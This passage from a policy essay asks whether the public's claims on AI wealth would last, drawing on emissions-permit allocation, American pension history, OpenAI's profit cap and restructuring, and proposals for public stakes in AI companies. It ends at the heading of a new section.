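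A later attempt failed. In 2009 President Obama's budget assumed that the government would auction all the permits in a new carbon market, and opponents attacked the plan as "cap-and-tax". The House narrowly passed a bill that gave most of the permits away free in the early years, but the Senate gave up on its version in 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins mainly blame growing hostility between the parties, so free permits may help to pass a law without being enough.

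The sulphur figures also don't apply to AI wealth. Clean air is worth the same to the public whoever holds the allowances, but if owners demand half of the AI wealth in return for agreeing to share it, the public loses half of its benefit. The deal then leaves people better off only if the other half is more than they could expect to get without it.

The British figures suggest that the price is often negotiable. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate their losses, and a government that doesn't calculate the break-even point for itself may pay three times what it needs to. This calculation is harder for AI, because nobody knows what the companies would earn under either arrangement.

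A rule written in 2040 would favour whoever was strong in 2040, so waiting won't necessarily avoid rewarding incumbents. If power over AI spreads out in the meantime, because good models become cheap and many firms can offer them, the later rule may well be fairer. If a few companies pull further ahead, they will be able to demand more in return for their agreement than they can now.

### Gains that governments could take back

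Since some payment to incumbents may be unavoidable, it matters whether a later government can reduce it. The sulphur law is unusually explicit that an allowance "does not constitute a property right" and that nothing in the law limits the government's power to end or restrict it.

In the 2000s, officials wanted deeper cuts because research had shown how much the pollution harmed people's lungs and hearts, but the 1990 law gave them no power to lower the cap. In 2005 they tried to get round this with a rule that made plants in many eastern states hand over three allowances for each ton instead of one. The price of allowances rose above $1,200 a ton, partly because buyers expected a shortage. A court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a single day. The replacement rule restricted trade between states, so companies had little use for the national allowances,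 which sold for 56 cents at the government's 2012 auction.

The government had wiped out almost all the allowances' value without cancelling them, and holders had no property right to base a claim on. That is reassuring if the holders are companies that got a windfall, but alarming if they are citizens. A parliament could give people a claim on AI companies in similar words, and a later change in some other rule could leave them with nothing. A government that wanted to protect people would therefore make incumbents' privileges easy to withdraw and the public's claim hard to withdraw, though incumbents would probably bargain for the reverse.

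Legal wording isn't enough, though. An American broadcasting licence doesn't confer ownership of a frequency either, yet broadcasters received $10 billion for giving up channels, because they had viewers, local influence and friends in Congress, and the government wanted the channels quickly. Rights also become harder to take away once people have traded them, a problem the economist Gordon Tullock called the transitional gains trap in 1975. If an early rule makes AI companies more valuable, their share price rises at once. A pension fund that buys the shares a year later pays a price that already includes the rule's full benefit. If parliament then repeals the rule, the fund loses money, although the original owners made the gain.

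One way to avoid this is to write the end of the privilege into the rule from the start, so that buyers take it into account. The EU has tried this for steel, cement and other industries. It planned to phase out their free allowances between 2026 and 2034 while bringing in a levy on the carbon in imported goods. The levy is meant to replace free allowances by making importers pay the same carbon costs as local producers (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

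The timetable has only partly held. In July 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed extending it to 2038. Eurometal's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* compares the percentage of free allocation left each year for the industries the levy covers.

| Year | Existing law | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% |
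| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2034 | 0% | 15% |
| 2038 | 0% | 0% |

The biggest cuts come towards 2030, and the industries have been lobbying hard as those cuts approach. In November 2026 governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to cushion energy-intensive industries with about 121 million free allowances until 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. At €80 each, those would be worth nearly €10 billion. The schedule still matters because it makes the industries campaign for every extension, instead of making their opponents campaign for every cut.

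The Commission also wants to attach conditions to the extra years. From 2031, companies would get 80 per cent of the free allowances only if they had submitted plans to invest in cleaner production in Europe, and the other 20 per cent only after proving that they had made the investments and cut their emissions. ICAP, an international forum of governments that run carbon markets, says that companies moving production out of the EU would have to return allowances received under these terms. A government that gave AI companies tax relief could likewise reclaim it from any company that moved its profits abroad.

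Of these terms, only the import levy can weaken the threat to leave Europe that won companies their free allowances. A steelmaker that leaves will still pay for its carbon when it sells steel there. A country could similarly tax what AI companies sell to its residents, wherever the companies and their data centres are. That would work for as long as the companies wanted those customers, but they would have less reason to if residents lost their incomes and could buy little.

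## Do promises won at the height of bargaining power last?

Europe's steelmakers won concessions because they could threaten to leave, and American car workers won theirs after the Second World War because they could stop the assembly lines. The car workers' gains included defined-benefit pensions, which pay a set income for life. Employers promise these pensions while they need the workers, but most of the money falls due after the workers retire and can no longer strike. These pensions are therefore the closest large test of whether a claim can outlast the bargaining power that won it.

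### What the car workers won

Ford's workers turned down a pension in 1947 and took a wage rise instead. Two years later, with a strike looming, Ford agreed to a pension fund. According to *Ford Offers Workers a Pension Plan for the First Time*, the company would pay in $20 million a year, and workers with 30 years' service would have $100 a month to retire on, triple what they would get from Social Security alone. Chrysler accepted the same $100 but didn't want to set money aside for it in advance. According to the United Auto Workers union's own history, its members at Chrysler struck for 104 days in 1950 to get a funded plan (UAW).

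That May, General Motors (GM) signed a five-year contract that *Fortune* magazine called the Treaty of Detroit. It gave workers a pension of $1.50 a month for each year of service, on top of Social Security, so someone with 25 years would get $37.50 a month from the company. The contract would cost GM about $1 billion, but MotorCities, a Michigan heritage organisation, explains that the company thought predictable labour costs were worth the money. The union had earlier sought a voice in production and investment, but *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* describes how the agreements of 1948 and 1950 limited its demands to wages and benefits.

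Other employers had similar reasons to agree. They could deduct pension contributions from their taxable profits, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1948 that they must bargain over pensions if a union asked. Social Security could also reduce their pension costs. *GM Contract Goes Into Effect Following Heavy Approval Vote* (1950), an article in the union's newspaper, reported that the parts maker Budd would top up a worker's Social Security to a total of $100 a month, so an increase in Social Security could save the company money. At Trailmobile, a smaller firm, the union avoided this by fixing the company's contribution at six cents an hour, whatever happened to Social Security.

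Even the funded plans started with large shortfalls. They gave workers credit for years worked before the plan existed, when nobody had set money aside, and companies typically spread that cost over about 30 years. Each later benefit increase added to the shortfall, so a company could make every payment on time and still have a fund that was far too small.

### Studebaker

In December 1963 the carmaker Studebaker announced that it would close its main plant, in South Bend, Indiana. The company's pension plan was 13 years old. About 3,600 older and retired workers received their full pensions, according to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer that Congress later created. Another 4,500 workers had vested, meaning they had served long enough to keep their pension rights if they left. Business Insurance (2014) reports that the fund could pay them only about 15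 cents for each dollar of pension they had earned. Younger workers who hadn't vested got nothing.

None of this broke the law. LexisNexis' *ERISA at 50* explains that an employer could then end a plan without having funded all the vested benefits. *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business* (Wooten, 2001) shows that the union was worried about this before Studebaker closed, and traces its concern to the end of the pension plan at Packard, another carmaker. The union worked out a proposal for pension insurance in the early 1960s, and Studebaker gave it a case that politicians would notice.

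Congress took another ten years to act. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) of 1974 set minimum standards for vesting and funding and created the PBGC, which charges employers premiums and pays pensions when a plan fails. The law also banned employers from cutting accrued benefits, the pension a worker has already earned. Unions had won car workers their pensions through bargaining and had raised the problem, but they weren't the main force behind the law. In his later book, Wooten credits a media campaign that won over the public and overwhelmed both business and organised labour.

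### The right to keep and the right to earn

ERISA protects the pension a worker has already earned but doesn't entitle her to keep building it up. An employer can "freeze" a plan, so that nobody earns further benefits, as long as it gives notice and its union contracts allow it.

Suppose a plan pays 1.5 per cent of final salary for each year of service. A 45-year-old who has worked there for 20 years and earns $60,000 has built up a pension of $18,000 a year from age 65 (0.015 × 20 × $60,000). If the plan continues and her salary only keeps up with prices, she will retire after 40 years on $36,000 a year in today's money. Now suppose the company freezes the plan today and prices rise by 3 per cent a year.

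| | Yearly pension at 65, in today's money |
|---|---|
| Plan continues | $36,000 |
| Plan frozen, with the earned pension rising with prices | $18,000 |
| Plan frozen, with the earned pension fixed in dollars | about $10,000 |

The company is paying every dollar it promised, but she gets little more than a quarter of the pension she expected. She lost half of it when the freeze ended her right to earn more benefits. Inflation then cut the value of the rest by nearly half, because benefits in a frozen plan no longer rise with her salary.

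Inflation also ate into pensions that companies never froze. The GM contracts raised wages with the cost of living but set the pension as a fixed number of dollars. By 1952 the union was asking for more than the $125 a month that GM pensioners then received, and Time's *Wages & Salaries* noted that the company didn't have to reopen the contract until 1955 and was in no hurry to reply. Most private American pensions still don't rise automatically with prices. Between 1973 and 1982 prices more than doubled, so a retiree on a fixed pension lost over half of its value unless the union or the company chose to raise it. (How to measure a claim so that it holds its value is a subject of its own.)

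### How many people still earn one

In 1980, 28.3 million people were earning a defined-benefit pension in large plans, according to the Labor Department's *Number of Active Participants in Pension Plans with 100 or More Participants*. The United States had about 74 million private-sector jobs that year, so these plans covered nearly four in ten private workers. In March 2026, 9 per cent of private workers were in a defined-benefit plan, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026). Another 5 per cent worked for an employer that offered such a plan but weren't in it.

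Individual accounts, usually 401(k)s, replaced most of these pensions. The employer may contribute but promises no set income, and the worker bears the risk of poor investment returns or of outliving the savings. The Congressional Research Service's *A Visual Depiction of the Shift from Defined Benefit…* (2026) and the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, both give counts based on Labor Department records.

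| Year | Earning a defined-benefit pension (millions) | In individual-account plans (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 27.2 | 11.2 |
| 1998 | 23 | 50 |
| 2010 | 17 | 73 |
| 2021 | 12 | 88 |
| 2023 | 11.1 | 96.4 |

The right-hand column overstates participation in the accounts. Since 2005 it has included people who could contribute but don't, and it counts anyone in two plans twice. But the old system was also worse than people remember. Many workers changed jobs before they vested and never drew a pension. The Congressional Research Service reports an argument that the cheaper accounts, though a weaker claim than a pension, may have brought retirement income to a larger share of private workers.

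### When the employer goes bankrupt

United Airlines ended its pension plans in 2005 during its bankruptcy. The plans covered more than 120,000 people and were short by almost $10 billion. The PBGC, the federal pension insurer, took them over and covered about two thirds of the gap, and workers and retirees lost around $3 billion. Pilots lost the most. The PBGC's limit in 2005 was about $45,600 a year for someone retiring at 65 but only about $29,600 at 60, the age at which pilots then had to stop flying, and many had earned far larger pensions.

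Such losses were the exception. The insurer's own studies have found that more than four in five people in the plans it takes over get everything they had earned.

Bargaining power could still affect whose pensions were paid in full. When GM made its parts division, Delphi, an independent company in 1999, the unions obtained a promise from GM to make up any shortfall in their members' pensions. Delphi handed its pension plans to the PBGC in 2009. GM went through its own bankruptcy that year but still paid, since it needed those unions' members to build cars. About 20,000 of Delphi's salaried retirees had no such promise, and many lost a large part of their pensions.

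ERISA and the PBGC don't cover state and local government pensions, so city employees rely on other protections. When Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013, Michigan's constitution barred governments from diminishing or impairing the pensions people had earned. A federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut them anyway. The final settlement took 4.5 per cent from the pensions of most former city workers and ended their cost-of-living increases, while retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions and lost part of their increases. The cuts would have been much deeper if charitable foundations, the state and the city's art museum had not contributed more than $800 million to stop creditors from forcing a sale of the museum's paintings.

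A constitutional clause protected Detroit's pensioners less than ordinary federal law and an insurer protected most of United's pensioners. The clause established what the city owed, but it didn't put any money in the pension fund.

### The plans that needed a rescue

The insurer could also run short of money. In industries such as trucking, where workers move between many small firms, unions and employers run joint funds known as multi-employer plans. If one company fails, the others have to cover its workers' pensions. After Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, many unionised firms closed, and the survivors were left supporting far more retirees than they had drivers. The PBGC's separate insurance for these plans charged low premiums and guaranteed no more than $12,870 a year to someone with 30 years' service. By the late 2010s, that insurance was heading for insolvency too.

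In 2014 Congress responded by loosening the ban on cutting accrued benefits. A multi-employer plan that was running out of money could ask the Treasury for permission to reduce pensions, even for people who had already retired. The largest applicant, the Teamsters union's Central States fund, proposed deep cuts, but the Treasury rejected them in 2016 after retirees protested. Some smaller plans did make cuts.

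In March 2021, seven years after loosening the ban, Congress passed the American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law that gave failing multi-employer plans enough money to pay full benefits until 2051 and required them to restore the benefits they had cut. Central States alone received about $36 billion for some 350,000 workers and retirees, and the total for all plans has passed $70 billion. The law passed the Senate by 50 votes to 49, so one senator changing sides would have defeated it. Retirees kept their pensions because they and their unions still had votes and allies in 2021.

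### Trying to win the pensions back

In 2007, when GM, Ford and Chrysler were in deep trouble, the union agreed that new workers would not get the traditional pension, while existing members kept theirs. The people who lost the right had not yet been hired, so they had no vote on the contract. GM's plan was still in force when the union signed its *Supplemental Agreement Covering Pension Plan* (2019), nearly 70 years after the Treaty of Detroit, but nobody hired since 2007 was earning a pension under it.

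By 2023 the union was much stronger. Unemployment was low, the carmakers were making large profits, and a six-week strike against all three companies won raises of 25 per cent over four and a half years. The union had also demanded the old pensions for everyone hired since 2007, but the companies instead agreed to pay 10 per cent of wages into those workers' individual accounts.

Boeing's machinists had a similar experience. In 2014 they voted, by 51 per cent to 49, to let the company freeze their pensions after it threatened to build a new airliner elsewhere. They struck for more than seven weeks in 2024 and won a 38 per cent pay rise, but their pensions stayed frozen. Employers found it easier to raise wages, which they can renegotiate in a few years, than to take on another pension promise that might last 60 years.

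University staff in Britain did regain the pension terms they had lost. Their national scheme, which was still open to new members, cut the rate at which staff earned pensions in April 2022. After repeated strikes, the universities restored the old terms from April 2024. The staff were also lucky, because rising interest rates had turned the scheme's deficit into a surplus, so the universities could restore the benefits while paying lower contributions. The staff's bargaining power seems to have worked when the pensions had also become cheaper to fund.

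### Was it the loss of union power?

Private-sector union membership in the United States fell from about 20 per cent of workers in 1980 to about 6 per cent today, which may explain the decline in pensions. The Congressional Research Service doesn't mention this explanation. It says employers prefer individual accounts for reasons that include lower and more predictable costs and simpler administration, and that some workers prefer an account they can take to their next job.

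Companies' motives for dropping pensions don't explain when they became able to drop them, but the promise also became much more expensive, mainly because interest rates fell. Suppose a company promises $10,000 a year for 20 years, with the first payment 21 years from now. If its fund earns 8 per cent a year, the company must set aside about $21,000 today. At 4 per cent, it must set aside about $62,000. Longer lives matter less here, because at 4 per cent, paying for 24 years instead of 20 raises the cost by only about an eighth.

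Interest rates do not fully explain the closures, however, because few employers reopened their plans after rates jumped in 2022. IBM was an exception, crediting its staff with a new kind of guaranteed benefit from 2024. The share of private-sector workers with access to a defined-benefit plan fell from 20 per cent in 2010 to 14 per cent in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Retirement Benefits in the Private Sector*, and it was still 14 per cent in 2026.

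Regulation also played a part, most clearly in small firms. The Department of Labor's *Private Pension Plan Bulletin Historical Tables and Graphs 1975-2022* (2024) counts 148,168 defined-benefit plans with fewer than 100 members in 1986 and 47,104 in 1996, a fall of 68 per cent. The number of larger plans fell by 32 per cent. Most small firms had little union presence, so weak unions can't account for much of the fall there. Congress had tightened the tax and funding rules in 1986 and 1987, and compliance costs such as actuaries' fees are much higher per worker in a firm with 20 staff than in a large one. These small plans had few members, so their decline matters less for the number of workers who lost out.

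In recent Labor Department surveys, about 66 per cent of unionised private workers had access to a defined-benefit plan, compared with about 11 per cent of other private workers. If union membership were still 20 per cent and those two rates stayed the same, access would be roughly 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 11 = 22 per cent instead of today's 14, reversing about a third of the decline since 1980. The true effect of unions could be larger, because some companies without unions used to offer good pensions to keep unions out, or smaller, because unions survived best in the old, large firms that would have had pensions anyway.

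Britain's experience is a reason not to put more weight on unions than that. Private-sector union membership there is about twice the American rate, but defined-benefit pensions collapsed at least as thoroughly. About 8 million private-sector employees belonged to workplace pension schemes in 1967, most of them defined-benefit, and fewer than a million are still earning such a pension. British law protects earned pensions better than American law in one respect, because employers must raise the part earned since 1997 with prices, up to a limit. Britain has also had a public insurer since 2005. These rules made each new year of pension more expensive to promise, and companies that could no longer shrink the old promises stopped making new ones, so protecting the pensions people have already earned can make it harder for them to earn more.

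Lost union power therefore looks like one large cause among several. Unions had the most influence over how promises were cut back, including whether existing members kept their plan and who received a top-up in a bankruptcy.

### Which protections worked

Vesting determined who had a claim and cost employers little. The 1974 law generally required it after ten years, and Congress later cut this to five for most plans. Keeping the pension fund separate from the company mattered more, because United's other creditors couldn't touch the money already in it. But separation didn't ensure that the fund had enough money, and companies in the 1980s still ended well-funded plans and kept the surplus until Congress taxed the practice heavily.

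The outside guarantor did best when failures were scattered. The PBGC could cover United because thousands of healthy employers in other industries were paying premiums. Its insurance for multi-employer plans depended on a few declining industries, and taxpayers had to bail it out. If AI companies insured one another's promises to the public, the arrangement would be more like the multi-employer program, since whatever made one company stop paying would probably affect the rest. A guarantor would need money from outside the industry, and in a heavily automated economy there might not be much.

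All three protections were backed by a legislature that still had reasons to listen. American voters got the 1974 law and the 2021 rescue, but the same political system also produced the 2014 law that allowed pension cuts. Detroit's pensioners had their rights written into the state constitution and still needed donors. We can't tell from pensions how any of these arrangements would hold up if most people had no work to withdraw, because throughout this history retirees had working children, working neighbours and unions that employers still needed.

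The distinction between earned and future rights applies to plans for sharing AI wealth. Suppose a government credits every adult with one share in a public fund for each year of residence. A later parliament could honour those shares but issue no more, leaving anyone who turned 18 afterwards with nothing. The people with shares might not object much, just as the car workers in 2007 kept their own pensions and accepted that new colleagues would have none. A rule against closing the scheme to newcomers while keeping it open to existing members would at least give members who still had some leverage a reason to defend newcomers who had none.

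## What claims on AI wealth have been offered so far, and have they held?

In 2019, when it had about 100 employees, OpenAI made the best-known promise to share the wealth from AI. It was under no pressure like the strike threats American car workers had to make to get their pensions. OpenAI replaced the promise six years later, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion.

### The profit cap

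OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a company that could take investors' money and limited how much investors and employees could earn from it. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit would own everything above that.

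In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million reaches the limit when that money has returned $1 billion. If the same investment would have returned $5 billion in an ordinary company, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, it negotiated them with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they were down to "single digits". But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

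The cap resembled the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The cap didn't entitle any particular person to a payment, because the nonprofit's board would decide how to spend the money. OpenAI also left itself room to change the arrangement, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

### The stake that replaced it

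In October 2025 OpenAI abolished its cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold. Microsoft has roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors have the remaining 47 per cent. The deal also changed what happens to Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reaches AGI.

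Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits for all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, an invented total, and the company paid those investors and employees before the nonprofit got anything. Both assumptions are simplifications.

| Total value OpenAI produces for its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
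|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion |

The warrant would reduce the gap in the bottom row, but OpenAI did not publish how many shares it covers. To close the gap completely, the warrant would have to give the Foundation another 72 per cent of the company. The cap was therefore worth most if AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income, which is when people would most need it.

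OpenAI defended the change in two main ways. In a statement before the deal, it argued that the change would let it raise the capital its mission required. Investors had made this a condition, and the Japanese firm SoftBank could have cut its planned investment sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI also argued that a stake is worth something today, whereas the cap would have paid the nonprofit nothing unless OpenAI became hugely profitable, so anyone who doubted that OpenAI would ever be worth trillions should have preferred the stake. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

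In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and gave them up for far too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. His argument is strongest if AGI succeeds commercially, which investors were also betting on when they valued the company at $500 billion.

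The timing resembles Vernon's obsolescing bargain. In 2019 the cap cost investors almost nothing, because hardly anyone expected a hundredfold return. But someone who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would have reached the cap at a value of around $300 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares, so by 2025 the cap could have been reducing the earliest investors' returns. Unlike Chile's government, the investors didn't simply take what they wanted. The nonprofit's board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously, although nearly all its members were also going to sit on the company's board.

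At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Divided among everyone on Earth, these holdings would come to about $20 each. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. It has committed a further $25 billion, initially to health and to protecting society from AI risks, but Taylor's announcement set no date for spending it.

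### Who can enforce a promise to humanity?

In Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, the state attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has similar powers over charities that operate there. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after both officials objected.

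The attorneys general then set conditions for letting the deal go ahead. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

These conditions protect the Foundation's control much better than its money. Neither state set a minimum for the Foundation's share of the company or for how much it must give away. The control could also end, because under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) it lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of shares, which its board may give up. The board must warn the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to weaken its control rights, which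 gives the state time to go to court but not an automatic veto. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival AI company, sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He argued that its leaders had used the $38 million he donated to build a for-profit company. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed his claims. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*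 (2026).

Musk could at least try to sue because he was a donor. Ordinary members of the public usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so they rely on attorneys general, whom voters elect in both California and Delaware. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general's consent to its restructuring, and they used that leverage to get the nonprofit's control back. Investors, who had more to withhold, got the cap on their returns removed.

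### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a claim that would not depend on companies' goodwill. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, would put half of the shares in large AI companies into a public fund. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips and other computing equipment, or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days, so that the public got half of that part alone.

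The companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and someone who had owned 10 per cent of it would then own 5 per cent. Roll Call (2026) describes this as a one-time tax, but the public would keep its half when the company issued more shares. If the company gave 10 million new shares to its staff, it would have to give the fund another 10 million. The OpenAI Foundation has no comparable protection in its published terms, and its 26 per cent stake can shrink whenever OpenAI sells new shares.

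*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, puts the fund at about $7 trillion at current valuations. A payout of 5 per cent a year would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. It's unclear where the cash would come from, because the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none. If the companies paid out 1 per cent of their value a year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. With half the votes, the fund might be able to press for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

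A seven-member commission would manage the shares, vote with them and choose directors for the companies' boards. The President would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment, as well as financial solvency.

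It would be much easier to cut the payments than to dilute the shares. The bill authorises Congress to pay out 5 per cent of the fund's value but doesn't oblige it to, so a Congress that needed money for something else could leave people with less, as Alaska's politicians have done with that state's oil dividend. A later Congress could also repeal the law by an ordinary majority and sell the shares. The limit on dismissing commissioners might not survive, since the Supreme Court has grown sceptical of such limits. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, arguing that the tax seized their property without compensation.

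Critics on the right object to the government's role. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with income from resources the state already owned or controlled. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* also reports DeHaven's warning that a government can't regulate, prosecute and buy from a company neutrally while owning part of it. The American Action Forum adds that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

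The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* calls the bill a good start but raises a different concern. Taxpayers' income would depend on companies that replace workers and burn fossil fuels, so the public would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset". Voters who receive a yearly cheque from AI profits might hesitate to support a safety rule that reduces it, which would weaken their leverage over the companies.

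Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and the President could veto it.

### What the companies have offered

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes sharing wealth mainly through a public fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It also suggests support that would start automatically when economic measures reach set levels. Sanders cites the fund in his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* to support the bill, but the sentence he quotes doesn't specify a percentage or who would have to contribute. The summary also cites OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which has proposed national wealth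 funds with stakes in AI.

In June, OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. In July, Mint reports, it emerged that Altman had held private talks about offering the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. He suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund so that the public could share in their growth.

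At the valuations investors had set by June, 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $43 billion and 5 per cent of Anthropic about $48 billion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of the combined stake each year, each American would get about $13 a year. The payments would be large only if the companies grew enormously. At a hundred times those valuations, each American would get about $1,300 a year.

Whoever ran the government would control the fund and could sell its shares, unless a law provided otherwise. The companies would find it harder to take the shares back, but they can withdraw the offer until they sign something. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance, because a government that owned part of them would be more likely to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. If so, giving up 5 per cent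 could be cheap for the companies. The offer also suggests that they think the government can still do them considerable harm or good.

### What the government already owns

President Donald Trump has been enthusiastic about public stakes. In June 2026 he announced that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that "the public will become very rich". In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that the President can't create one by executive order.

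The administration has instead bought shares in individual companies. The Cato Institute counts 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, published around the start of December 2026. By February the government had committed about $10 billion, or roughly $30 per American, mostly for a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. It also holds about 2 per cent of GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, and 10 per cent of Trilogy Metals, a mining company. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions. None of the main holdings CBS News describes is in a company that develops leading AI models.

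The President has said it is "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, though he has also mentioned legal worries, such as accusations of insider trading. The government already collects an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China, without owning any of Nvidia.

The Intel deal shows how much leverage a government can have over a company that needs its help. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. Days later he suggested that Intel give the government a 10 per cent stake, and the chief executive agreed. In return the government provided up to $8.9 billion. An AI company waiting for a power connection or a defence contract might agree to a similar request just as quickly.

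But the leverage belonged to the President. Congress did not approve the purchases, and citizens got no right to a dividend or a vote. The next President could sell the shares, since no law created a permanent fund to hold them. DeHaven wants the government to sell, and he expects Democrats in Congress to investigate the stakes in 2027.

### How much support a public stake has

In June 2026 the research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults, and 69 per cent supported "forcing" AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, Financial Express reports. With a random sample of that size, chance alone would usually move the result by only two or three percentage points. The word "forcing" probably put some people off, so the wording doesn't look slanted towards a yes.

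The result may still overstate how firmly people hold this view. Few had heard the arguments against the idea, and most had probably not thought about who would pay. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, including millions of workers with individual retirement accounts. Those workers would receive the public dividend, but part of their savings would be transferred to the fund, and a campaign against the bill would presumably tell them so.

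Public opinion also gives people leverage only if they vote on it, and the poll doesn't show whether many would choose a candidate because of AI stakes. AI executives seem to expect politicians to settle for much less than voters tell pollsters they want, which partly explains the gap between the 5 per cent that Altman suggested and the 50 per cent that most respondents would take by force. If politicians do settle for less, the people surveyed can't strike, unlike most of the workers in Chile's copper mines or Detroit's car plants, and for now their main chance to change the outcome is the next election.

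## Should the claim be a floor, a share or ownership?

Altman offered the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, and Sanders wants half of every large AI company. A government could instead promise everyone a fixed income. The better choice for people depends mostly on how large the economy becomes and who earns the profits, and nobody knows either.

A floor is a guaranteed minimum that doesn't depend on how rich the economy becomes, such as an income that always buys the same food, clothes and medicine. A share is a claim to a fixed percentage of some base, such as national output or company profits. A government would usually collect it as a tax and pay it out in cash. Ownership is a kind of share in which people, or a public fund acting for them, hold company stock, receive dividends and may have voting rights.

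### The same economy under three claims

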